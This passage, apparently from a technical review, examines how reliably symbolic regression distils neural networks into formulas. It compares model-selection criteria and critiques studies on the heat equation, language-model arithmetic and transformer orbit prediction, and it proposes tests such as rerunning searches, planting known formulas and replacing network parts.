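| AICc | 11 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 7.4 |
| AIC | 13 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 4 | 8.9 |
| Bootstrap error estimate | 13 | 48 | 33 | 20 | 7 | 27 | 74 | 31.7 |
| Training error | 77 | 86 | 91 | 77 | 26 | 21 | 54 | 61.7 |

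No criterion ranked the true formula first for any of the seven functions. Description length gave it the best mean rank, but BIC ranked it higher than description length did for four functions and had the better median rank, 5 against 6. With only seven functions, that is no real difference. The stronger argument for description length is prediction. Its top-ranked formulas had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new data for six of the seven functions, and they were also the shortest.

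The ranks under training error are puzzling, because if all 100 rivals had lower training error than the true formula, it should have come last every time. Soltani and colleagues don't explain this. They may have compared the mutants with the true formula using its original constants when building the pool, then retuned those constants before ranking. Or some mutants may have been the true formula written in another form.

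Two features of the design made the task easier for the criteria with strong penalties. Soltani and colleagues gave AIC, BIC and description length the true noise level, which a researcher with real data rarely knows. Suppose the true formula's mean squared error equals the noise variance, and a rival cuts that error by 30% on 100 points by fitting noise. With the noise level fixed at its true value, the rival gains 15 nats. If each formula's own errors set the noise level, it gains 18. (The bootstrap method had to estimate the noise for itself, which may partly explain its poor results.)

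The pool of competing formulas matters more, because a real search also returns short, rough approximations that fit worse than the true formula. A criterion that penalises complexity too heavily will tend to choose one of those. Soltani and colleagues kept only mutants that fitted better than the true formula, so their test detected overly lenient criteria well but overly strict ones poorly. Even so, description length may have been too strict on the sixth function, where it did not select larger formulas that predicted new data better.

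### Twenty real datasets and no reliable criterion

Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic candidates in *Comparative Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression Using Genetic Programming*, with much less encouraging results. They ran PySR on 20 real-world datasets, ranked its formulas separately by training error, AIC, BIC, description length and PySR's score, and compared each ranking with the ranking by error on new data. No criterion was reliable across the datasets. Criteria often overfitted if they mainly rewarded accuracy and could underfit if they mainly rewarded simplicity. PySR's score sometimes helped but was often unstable.

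Soltani and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement but leave the question open. One is that real data may violate the assumption of independent, normally distributed errors, which their synthetic data satisfied by construction. The other is that PySR's candidates came from a search rather than from mutations of a known answer. The studies also measured success differently. Soltani and colleagues looked mostly at the top of each ranking, whereas Ramlan and colleagues used a correlation over all the candidates. A criterion could rank an excellent formula first and still score badly on that correlation if it put the mediocre ones in the wrong order.

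A May 2026 study by Kronberger and colleagues helps distinguish between these explanations. They compared criteria in 34 settings, about half of them synthetic and half drawn from standard benchmarks and engineering data, with 100 runs in each. They generated the candidates with a genetic search and estimated the noise level from each formula's own errors. They estimated an 89% chance that the formula chosen by description length would predict new data better than the one chosen by AIC, and a 73% chance that it would predict better than the one chosen by BIC. So description length can do well without a known noise level or a pool of mutants.

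The advantage seems to come from penalizing the formula's expression tree. When Kronberger and colleagues added the same penalty to BIC, description length's chance of beating it fell to 52%, which they treat as a tie. The penalty matters most when data are scarce or noisy. On the noisiest version of one synthetic problem, the median R² on new data was −39 for formulas chosen by AIC, −19 for BIC and −0.02 for description length. On another problem with 1,000 data points, BIC did slightly better than description length.

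A rerun of a 2022 competition supports the same conclusion. Operon, a genetic search program, originally came fourth overall. *GECCO2022 Symbolic Regression Competition* reports that a version using description length to choose from the final front achieved the best overall score on the synthetic problems.

These results conflict less with Ramlan and colleagues' than they seem to, because a criterion can be better on average and still do worse on a particular dataset. Kronberger and colleagues' own results include such cases. On measurements from a chemical distillation tower, the formulas chosen by AIC had a median R² of 0.958, and those chosen by description length had 0.935. Kronberger and colleagues could not make the search overfit these data even with longer formulas and more generations. They suspect this was because someone had shuffled the time series before dividing it into training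 and test sets. Measurements taken moments apart could then end up in different sets, so a formula that followed the training points closely would also do well on the test points.

Of these cases, the tower data are most like a densely sampled network, where the longest formulas also tend to have the lowest error on held-out points. AIC's light penalty would probably look best for a network too, if judged by that error.

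## Whether the formula describes what the network computes

None of these criteria settles what the chosen formula shows about the network. A small example comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained a network to solve the heat equation, which governs how temperature spreads along a rod. The network had three layers of 32 tanh units. It saw only ten temperatures, but its training also penalised any violation of the heat equation. For positions x and times t between 0 and 1, distillation gave

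$$\sin(3.144x)\,e^{-1.981t}.$$

The exact solution is sin(πx)·e<sup>−1.974t</sup>, and the two differ by less than 0.003 anywhere in that range. Someone could use the distilled formula to make three claims about the network:

- It matches the network's outputs for x and t between 0 and 1.
- It matches the network's outputs for other values of x and t.
- Its parts correspond to steps inside the network, so that one part of the network works out a sine, another works out an exponential, and a third multiplies them.

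There is good evidence that the formula matches the network on the sampled domain. It cannot match everywhere, because tanh units level off for large inputs, so the network's output must settle to a constant as x grows, while the sine keeps oscillating. The fit provides no evidence about the network's internal steps, because layers of tanh units can approximate the product without computing the sine or the exponential.

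### From a good fit to a computation

The argument from "short and accurate" to "this is what the network computes" needs four premises:

1. The formula closely reproduces the network's outputs on the sampled inputs.
2. A formula this short would be unlikely to fit so well unless it captured the rule the network follows.
3. A formula that captures the rule will also match the network on inputs nobody sampled.
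4. A formula that matches the network everywhere describes how the network reaches its outputs.

It is easy to check how closely a formula fits the network, but a small average error can overstate the fit by hiding large errors on a few inputs. A researcher can address this by reporting the largest errors and where they occur, and by querying the network again near those inputs.

A formula's brevity is less impressive when the search has tried many formulas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that when the data allow several explanations, the chance of finding a spurious one grows with the number of candidates. The best reply is to compare the number of candidates with how closely the formula fits. There are about ten million ways to fill seven nodes from a list of ten symbols, so luck might produce a formula that agrees with the network to about seven digits in total.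 A formula that agrees to three digits at each of 1,000 points agrees to 3,000 digits in total. But this count treats the points as independent, and on a smooth curve they aren't. The sine and its tuned cubic agree at thousands of points between −1 and 1 because a few numbers can describe any gentle curve over a short range. The reply therefore rules out luck, but it doesn't rule out a different formula of similar shape.

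The formula's match with the heat-equation network does not extend to all unsampled inputs, and the same will usually be true of any network. A match everywhere is unnecessary if people use the network only on inputs like its training data. The researcher can then sample that region thoroughly and ignore the rest, but can conclude only that the formula summarises the network's behaviour over that range.

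A formula can match a network's outputs perfectly without describing how the network computes them. One network might compute (x + y)z by adding x and y and then multiplying by z, while another might compute xz and yz and then add them, and their outputs would be identical for every input. One could reply that "computes" often refers only to the result, as when we say that two calculators both compute square roots. On that reading, neither the fourth premise nor any claim about internal steps is necessary.

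Another reply is to fit a formula to each part of the network separately. This worked for the force laws, up to the arbitrary coordinates of the messages, because the graph network was designed so that it could compute the force between two particles in only one place. Tan and colleagues caution that a network without such constraints may spread one function over several components. A formula fitted to one of those components may then be meaningless.

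Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that even a well-established mechanism inside a model supplies only hypotheses about the world. Researchers who want to learn about nature, on this view, also need to test those hypotheses with evidence from outside the model.

### Multiplication in a small language model

The multiplication formula from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which an earlier section quoted, was one of four that Tan and colleagues distilled from the model's arithmetic. The other tasks were adding two three-digit numbers, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and counting the 1s in a string of six binary digits. For every task except counting, the correct equation was on the Pareto front, but the selection rule chose a longer one. For multiplication it chose

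$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right).$$

Tan and colleagues take this to suggest that the model gets these tasks mostly right, with some systematic errors added.

If both numbers are 500, sin x₀ is −0.468 and the fraction is 0.061, so the formula gives about 250,031 instead of 250,000, an error of roughly 0.01%. The fraction's absolute value is below 4 for all three-digit values of x₀ except 132, 223, 842 and 933, whose sines are all very close to 0.053. With the constants as printed, the formula multiplies x₁ by about −528 when x₀ is 132. That figure is unreliable because the printed constants are rounded, but any constants that round to the same values give the fraction an absolute value of at least 90 at all four numbers.

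When the model answers correctly, x₀x₁ has no error and the selected formula has a small one. The selected formula must still have a lower average error than x₀x₁, which is shorter, or they would not both be on the front. Its lower average error therefore comes entirely from problems that the model got wrong.

Those errors are systematic in the sense that the model should repeat them whenever it gets the same prompt, because Tan and colleagues had it pick its most probable next token every time. But repeatable errors don't necessarily follow a pattern from one problem to the next, and only such a pattern would justify treating the formula as the operation the model has learned.

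The pattern in this formula probably comes from the search. Tan and colleagues allowed only a single variable or constant inside a sine, so any sine of an input had to repeat every 2π, or about 6.28, regardless of the data. It is hard to see why errors in decimal multiplication would have that period. If the sample included one wildly wrong answer with x₀ = 223, a spike in the formula at that value could reduce the average error considerably while barely affecting the other problems. PySR's default rule would have discarded x₀x₁ if adding the spike, or anything else, cut its loss by more than a third.

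So it's more likely that the model made scattered errors and the operator set determined what the correction looked like. This isn't certain, because Tan and colleagues don't report the losses of these formulas or the number of problems in the sample. A count of correct answers would also help show whether "mostly right" is accurate.

Tan and colleagues also distilled more than a single calculation inside the network. The model could write up to 250 tokens, sometimes including step-by-step working, and a text-matching rule then extracted the final number. If the rule extracted the wrong number, the search would have treated it as an error in multiplication.

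Counting was the only task for which the correct equation never reached the front. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be related to proofs that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, cannot in general count exactly when their numerical precision is limited. But those proofs concern strings of any length, and every string here had length six. There are only 64 such strings, so it would be easy to list the model's answer for each one without having to infer any of them.

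### Five force laws from one transformer

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. The model predicted a planet's next position from its past positions with an R² above 0.9999. They wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r².

The transformer predicted only positions, so they trained it further to output the strength of the force, using about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. They then ran PySR separately on five different samples, each containing 1,000 of the transformer's force predictions.

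| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor | Missing variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | m₁ |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₂, r |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₂, r |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₂ |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp m₂)) | m₁, r |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer has no universal law and extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, gave another formula, m₁/exp(r).

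They also ran a control in which they replaced the transformer with an "oracle". It had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted each force from the two most similar training cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions on all five samples.

The control shows that the search could find Newton's law. The operators could express the law, it fit within the size limit of 20, and three runs of 100 iterations were enough when the predictions followed it closely. This is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions did not follow the law closely.

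It is much weaker evidence that the transformer used five other laws. According to the appendix, each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and all the predictions came from the same network, so there was only one function to describe. The differences between the formulas must therefore come from the random sampling and the randomness of the search, and a formula that described the network well should have turned up more than once.

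Vafa and colleagues report no measure of how well the five formulas fit, but some seem to fit badly, judging by their form. The cosine of a sine or cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so under the formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5, the strongest force could be at most 1.9 times the weakest. In the simulations, the planets' masses alone varied by a factor of up to 10,000. Either these formulas miss most of the variation in the transformer's predictions, or the predictions hardly varied. In either case, there is no reason to think that the network computes the cosine of a sine or cosine.

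The control also doesn't show what the search would return for a network that followed Newton's law only roughly. The oracle's errors were small because each prediction came from nearly identical cases. With larger errors, a search can miss the true law and return an unrelated formula, as the work on noise limits showed. Repeating the control with errors as large as the transformer's would show whether the odd formulas are evidence that the transformer doesn't follow Newton's law, or whether its predictions are just too inaccurate to tell.

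Evidence that does not involve formulas supports the study's main conclusion, that the transformer does not generalise by Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. On new orbits, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

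### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the transformer received its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers, initially random, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues tested what it had learned with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that reproduces a chosen quantity. The best weighted sum recovered the planet's coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. They argue that a network without an accurate map cannot work out distances, let alone forces, although they acknowledge that it might store the map in a form a linear probe would miss.

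They then trained transformers on simulated orbits using ordinary coordinates and added noise to the past positions so that small errors would not build up. This was enough for accurate predictions, but what each transformer represented internally depended on its context length, the number of past positions it could use.

There are two natural ways to predict an orbit. Kepler's method fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continues along it, which works best with a long record. Newton's method works out the force and updates the motion, which needs only the last two positions. Liu and colleagues probed the network for the quantities each method would need. For Newton's, these were the force's strength and its two components, and for Kepler's, the ellipse's size, shape and orientation. The table gives the approximate R² for the layer where each probe worked best.

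| Context length | Force quantities | Ellipse quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues say this is because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Anyone who chose between these networks by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that seems not to use forces.

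A distilled formula could easily mislead here. For a short time step Δt, and in units where the sun's pull on a planet at distance r is 1/r² per unit of mass, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf r_{i+1}=2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}-\Delta t^2\,\frac{\mathbf r_i}{|\mathbf r_i|^3},$$

where **r**<sub>i</sub> is the planet's position at step i. An accurate ellipse-fitting network would produce outputs that satisfy this equation too, because every orbit in its training data does. A search could return the equation from either network. A reader would recognise the inverse-square force in the last term and might conclude that the network computes it, which would probably be right for the short-context network and wrong for the other.

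The probes are better evidence about internal steps than a fit to the outputs, but they have limits. An R² of 0.9 is still substantial, and each network had enough information to work out both sets of quantities. A probe shows that a quantity is easy to read from the network's internal numbers, but the network may not use it. Liu and colleagues add that a researcher has to know in advance what to probe for, and that the network does not output Newton's equations.

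### What it takes for a part to correspond to a step

To show that a network uses a quantity, a researcher has to change that quantity and observe the output. For the earlier formula (x + y)z, if some part of the network holds the sum x + y, changing that part should change the output as the formula predicts. With inputs 1, 2 and 4, the output is 12. With inputs 5, 1 and 7, the sum x + y is 6. Copying the part that holds the sum from the second run into the first should change the first output from 12 to 6 × 4 = 24. A network that computes xz and yz separately has the same outputs, but no single part of it would pass this test for every input.

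Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn this idea into a definition. They treat both the network and the proposed computation as causal models, in which each variable depends on others. They then require a translation τ from the network's states to the computation's states, and a matching translation ω from changes in the network to changes in the computation, such that

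$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal L_i))=\text{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every permitted change i. Here 𝓛 is the network and 𝓗 is the proposed computation. In words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the computation.

Taken literally, this definition excludes nearly every distilled formula, because a formula only approximates its network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly objects that an all-or-nothing definition handles partial or imperfect explanations poorly. A researcher could allow some error in the equation, but would then have to choose how much.

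A more serious difficulty is that the definition can also be too easy to satisfy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any function, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One experiment tested language models with random, untrained weights on identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something, a task such models cannot do. The models still passed 100% of the tests in which one run's internal values replace another's, because the translation was flexible enough to supply the computation they lacked.

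Requiring the translation to be linear removes this problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored nonlinearly. They see no principled way to balance the translation's complexity against its accuracy, the same trade-off that made it hard to choose a formula. Geiger and colleagues also recognise that looser translations allow too many claims about what a network represents, and suggest approaching the problem through generalisation and prediction.

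Strict limits on the translation do not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits, or subsets of the network, that each reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate such as AND or OR to each unit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network that passed every intervention test, including at least one for each algorithm.

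Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

These were toy networks, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2 small, a real though old language model. The study analysed how the model performs the same kind of sentence task, using thousands of combinations of settings drawn from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement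 (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) placed it in the late layers.

Some of that disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time in the same comparison, so the method finds some real structure. The study covers one model and one task.

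One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, describe the same motions with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, whichever is more convenient. A distilled formula can meet this standard by matching the network's outputs over the range where people use it. But meeting the standard does not justify statements such as "the network computes the force", because other internal methods could produce the same outputs.

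### Training smoother networks

Even matching the network on the sampled domain can be hard, because networks often learn irregular functions and a search for short formulas tends to return smooth ones. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, measured this difference by the average size of the gradient, or how sharply the output responds to small changes in the inputs. The average was 34.9 for a network trained on Californian house prices and 0.63 for a formula fitted directly to the same data. The network predicted prices better, with an R² of 0.77 against the formula's 0.43.

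Dhar and colleagues blame this mismatch for the poor accuracy of many distilled formulas, and propose changing the network. One of their methods adds a penalty to the training loss for large gradients at the training points:

$$\text{loss}=\text{squared error}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\left[\lVert J_x f(x)\rVert^2\right],$$

where J<sub>x</sub>f is the gradient of the network f with respect to its inputs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other method limits how much each layer can amplify its inputs, which restrains the network everywhere, including far from the data.

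Across 20 datasets, the gradient penalty raised the average R² of the distilled formulas by 0.053, and the limit on amplification raised it by 0.036. Both methods improved R² on every dataset, mostly by small amounts. The gain from the gradient penalty was typically about 0.03, but it exceeded 0.2 on three datasets.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Dhar and colleagues tried eight penalty strengths for each smoothed network and kept whichever did best on the training data, while the ordinary network had no penalty to tune. Genetic searches vary from run to run, so the eight attempts may account for some of the improvement. In addition, the R² scores measure accuracy on test data, not how closely the formulas match the network.

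Smoothing can reveal the network's computation or change it, depending on how much accuracy the network loses. If a network becomes much smoother while its predictions stay as good, the sharp variations were probably accidents of training, and removing them may make the underlying relationship easier to find. For the house prices, smoothing with λ = 0.3 reduced the average gradient to 0.39, about a ninetieth of its original value, but it also lowered the network's R² from 0.77 to 0.56. The smoothed network was still more accurate than the directly fitted formula, but it computed a substantially different function from the original network.

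A formula distilled from the smoothed network describes that network. This is enough if people will use the smoothed network from then on, or if they only want a readable formula that predicts well. People can learn little from it about an ordinary network already in use, because that network's sharp variations are part of what it computes, even if they are accidental.

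## Tests that separate the network from the search

A distilled formula depends on the network, on the inputs where the researcher queried it, and on the search. To find out where a feature of the formula came from, a researcher can change one of these and keep the others fixed. Other tests start from a known answer or use the formula inside the network. Each test can catch a mistake that a good fit would hide, though no single test can prove that a formula is the right one.

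### Repeat the search

The easiest test is to rerun the search on the same recorded inputs and outputs. A researcher might try ten random seeds with the original settings, then change the operator set, and then the complexity measure. Formulas that look different can describe the same function, so it is better to compare their values on a common set of inputs and note which variables each one uses than to compare their text.

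Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicArena*, measured how repeatable the results of 15 search programs are. They ran each program three times, for up to three hours per run, on each of 50 problems with noise-free data from known formulas. Their stability score, from 0 to 100, is the cube root of a product of three numbers: how similar the runs' accuracy was, what share of runs gave a valid formula, and what share of formula pairs had the same structure when constants were ignored.

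PySR scored 31. A problem scores zero if no two runs find formulas with the same structure, and at most 69 if only one pair does. So if PySR's runs were all valid and similarly accurate, more than half of the problems had no two runs that agreed. Agreement is probably even rarer for formulas fitted to a network, because a network's outputs usually don't match any short formula exactly.

A search can also return the same poor formula every time, so repeatability doesn't guarantee quality. The program JAXSR scored 97 for stability but only 38 for accuracy, compared with PySR's 70. Another, TPSR, had the second-highest stability and the lowest accuracy of all 15.

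Changing the operator set often reveals more than changing the seed. For example, the formula for multiplication in a small language model had a correction that spiked wherever the sine of one input was near 0.053. If a search without sine produced a correction that affected the same few inputs, the model probably does make errors there. If the correction moved to other inputs or disappeared, the spikes came from the sine.

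A feature that persists through all these changes is unlikely to be an accident of one run or one set of operators. It may still be wrong outside the sampled inputs, and different searches can miss the same formulas. The fraction of runs in which it appears also isn't a posterior probability.

### Retrain the network

A researcher can test whether a formula depends on one particular network by training several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then distilling each one with the same settings. Repeating the search on each network, for example five times on each of five networks, also lets the researcher compare how much the formulas vary between networks with how much they vary between searches on one network.

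*Symbolic Density Estimators for Unnormalized Distributions* (2026) combines PySR with a network that learns a probability distribution, and reports results from 20 seeds on a problem from physics. R² was above 0.996 in seven runs, between 0.994 and 0.996 in eight, and lower in five. These results help show how reliable the method is, but if each new seed restarts both the training and the search, they don't show which of the two caused the variation.

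*UNIDE* (2026) isolates the effect of retraining, though in a different setting, where the network is used to find equations in noisy data. The study retrained one part of the system with five seeds and kept the other parts fixed. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the share of equations recovered exactly ranged from 59% to 93% across seeds at 10% noise. At 80% noise it ranged from 0% to 88%, so the success rate from a single training run would have depended heavily on the seed.

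Many distillation studies rely on a single network. In *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) distilled graph networks that predict properties of crystals, molecules and surfaces. They searched for a good network design with three random seeds, picked the best design for each task, and kept its seed for all later steps. Their formula for one solar-cell material links its band gap, which determines the light it absorbs, to the most extreme local bond lengths in the crystal. This hypothesis would be stronger if the same bond lengths kept appearing when the chosen design was retrained several times.

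For a quantity inside the network, the researcher should compare only features that don't depend on its arbitrary coordinates, such as the factor 1/r − 1 in the spring formulas.

If a formula persists across networks trained from different starting points, it reflects something that the training data and the network's design reliably produce, which may be a law or a bias that every network of this design shares. If it doesn't persist, it may still describe the original network correctly, because the other networks can compute different functions. Formulas from other networks matter little to someone auditing one network already in use.

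### Query where rival formulas disagree

When several formulas fit the recorded data about equally well, the researcher can query the network where their predictions differ most. *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints* (2023) uses the formulas on the Pareto front as a committee and makes the next query at the point where they disagree most. One of its measures of disagreement is the standard deviation of their predictions divided by the mean.

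Here is an invented example. Suppose a network was trained on inputs from 0 to 4, but the researcher queried it only between 0 and 1. Three formulas stay within 0.01 of each other over that range:

| x | e<sup>−x</sup> | 1/(1 + 0.877x + 0.842x²) | 1 − 0.942x + 0.310x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.779 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
| 0.75 | 0.472 | 0.469 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.163 | 0.356 |
| 3.2 | 0.041 | 0.080 | 1.160 |
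| 4 | 0.018 | 0.056 | 2.192 |

The three formulas differ most at x = 4, mainly because the quadratic turns upwards after x = 1.5. If the network returns 0.021 there, the exponential is the closest of the three. If it returns 0.3, all three are wrong there, and the researcher should add that point to the data and search again.

A single formula whose predictions are far from the others can dominate the choice of query point. The exponential and the ratio differ most at about x = 3.2, where the gap is 0.040. The gap is still 0.037 at x = 4, so one query there serves both purposes. When the two purposes conflict, it may be better to choose the point where the closest pair of formulas is furthest apart.

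The formulas disagree even more at x = 10, but that point is far outside the training data, so the disagreement alone doesn't justify querying there.

Disagreement among rival formulas also cannot reveal an error they all share. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case with two possible experiments. The current theory has one unknown constant, which affects only the first experiment, and it predicts an average of zero for the second. A program that picks whichever experiment reveals most about the constant will always choose the first, so it will never detect a nonzero average in the second.

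Ma and colleagues tested several strategies on 400 simulated systems, each with a mechanism missing from the initial theory, with at most 32 experiments per system. Spreading the experiments evenly led to the exact mechanism in 47% of cases, and choosing experiments where rival theories disagreed did so in 57.75%. Their method, which proposes a change to the theory together with an experiment to test it, succeeded in 89.5%. Querying a network usually takes far fewer resources than running an experiment, so a researcher can cover the whole training range evenly and then add points where the rival formulas disagree.

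A formula that passes predicts the network better than the listed rivals at the points queried, but it could still have an unlisted rival. Gao, Yi and Sun (2026), in *MorphingNet*, point out that adding ε((x − m)/r)<sup>N</sup> to any formula changes it by at most ε within a distance r of the midpoint m, but can change it enormously beyond that distance.

### Plant a known formula

Another test is to run the whole pipeline on a problem with a known answer. The researcher generates training data from a chosen formula, trains a network of the same design on it, and distils the network using the same settings as the real study. If the pipeline can't recover the chosen formula, its failure to find a similar formula in the real network is weak evidence that the network hasn't learned one.

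Tan and colleagues did this with four force laws and five versions of their graph network. Each version had two message components to distil per law, so eight attempts in all. They counted a formula as a success if it had the right form, even if it had a small extra constant or was missing one direction.

| Version of the network | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Messages limited to two numbers | 8 |
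| Messages pruned to two numbers during training | 8 |
| Penalty on large messages | 6 |
| Messages of 100 numbers, no penalty | 4 |
| Random messages, with a penalty for departing from a standard bell curve | 4 |

The laws were the same throughout, so the failures came from the networks or the search. A network's predictive accuracy was a poor predictor of whether distillation would succeed. On the spring problem, the network with random messages had an average error of 7.29, compared with 0.24 for the unrestricted network, but distillation found the right form in both messages of each network.

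A planted test should also use the same selection rule as the real study. Tan and colleagues distilled networks that had learned the solutions of three physics equations, and reported the formula of complexity 13 for each. For the heat equation and a wave equation, 13 is the complexity of the true solution under their operator weights, so a researcher who didn't know the solution wouldn't know to choose that complexity.

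For the third system, a damped oscillator, the distilled formula has the right general form but a slightly wrong frequency. It contains cos(19.625t), while the true solution contains cos(19.900t − 0.100). The lower frequency partly makes up for the missing phase shift, and the two expressions agree at t = 0.36.

When a planted test fails, a second test can help find the cause. The researcher skips the training and runs the search on the planted formula's own outputs. If the search succeeds on these exact outputs but fails on the network's, the network's errors probably caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues' oracle control was nearly this test.

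Some of the planted formulas should lie outside the operator set, to show what the pipeline returns when it can't give the right answer. Gao and colleagues' October 2026 study gives an example with MorphingNet, a network whose units are themselves formulas. As training adjusts a unit's constants, the unit can change smoothly from, say, an exponential into a damped wave. The trained network is therefore already an exact formula, though usually a long one. A second step shortens it by replacing its parts with familiar functions from a library, keeping each replacement only if the error stays within a fixed limit.

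Gao and colleagues applied this second step to 138 trained formulas. In 104 cases the library contained the functions that had generated the data, and the program recovered the generating formula in 96 of them. One formula with 519 constants, for instance, shrank to

$$y=0.796\,e^{z_2}\sin z_1,$$

where z₁ and z₂ are weighted sums of a few inputs. In five of the eight failures, the program kept a tanh where the true formula had an exponential.

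The other 34 formulas came from data generated with two functions that the library lacked, the error function and a Bessel function. The program recovered none of these exactly, but returned approximations with errors between 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, relative to the spread of the data. Someone who didn't know the true formula could easily have taken such a small error as proof that the program had found it.

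These results don't show how often ordinary distillation would succeed. An ordinary network is not a readable formula, so distillation has to approximate it, and the network has usually learned the planted formula only roughly. MorphingNet starts from a formula that already fits very closely and only has to shorten it, so it probably succeeds more often than most distillation pipelines would. The problem of missing functions applies to all of them.

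A successful planted test shows that the pipeline can recover a formula of that kind under similar conditions, but not that the real network follows the formula. Researchers should also plant rival formulas, because a pipeline that returns an inverse-square law for data from a different law can't be trusted when it finds one in a real network. Desmond and colleagues' artificial galaxy data exposed a similar weakness in a search that didn't use a network.

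### Put the formula in the network's place

A researcher can replace one part of a network with a formula for that part, then measure how well the altered network works. This tests whether the formula's errors matter for the task. The result is hard to interpret without controls, because the network may work well without that part at all.

Tan and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains a block called an MLP, which takes in 1,536 numbers and returns as many. That is far too many for symbolic regression, so they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few weighted sums that capture most of the variation. They kept 32 sums of the inputs and 8 of the outputs, then fitted one formula to each of the 8 output sums.

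Tan and colleagues started with the layers whose replacement did the least damage. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The original model's perplexity was about 10.8. In one control they skipped the MLP, and in the other they kept it but reduced its inputs to the same 32 sums and its outputs to the same 8.

| Layers changed | Formulas | Reduction only | MLP skipped |
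|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

The formulas always did less damage than skipping the MLPs, so they captured something useful. But with one layer changed, the difference was only 0.121, because the model worked almost as well without that MLP. When up to three layers were changed, reducing the dimensions did almost exactly as much damage as the formulas. Tan and colleagues conclude that the reduction, not the formulas, is the main source of the loss.

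The perplexity test can't single out one formula. The reduced MLP raised perplexity by 0.451, and a perfect formula for it would have done the same. The fitted formulas raised it by 0.444, so any errors they made did no harm overall, and other formulas with different errors might have done just as well. With ten layers changed, the formulas did much better than the reduced MLPs they were meant to imitate, which is evidence that they were not close copies.

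A stricter test would insert several rival formulas, including a plain weighted sum, and check whether the chosen one does better. It would measure performance on the task and also compare the altered network's outputs with the original's.

Averages over easy layers can also hide large failures. When Tan and colleagues changed one layer at a time, the formulas raised perplexity less than the reduction alone in 14 of the 28 layers and more in the other 14. In the second layer, the reduction raised perplexity by 4.8 and the formulas by 1,982.

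### When the replacement beats the network

The Lorenz experiment shows even more clearly that better performance can mean lower fidelity. Tan and colleagues trained their network on one long simulated trajectory of this chaotic system, then replaced its central part with three formulas. On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the network's average squared error was 8.2 and the formulas' was 15.7. On 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the formulas had much lower error than the network.

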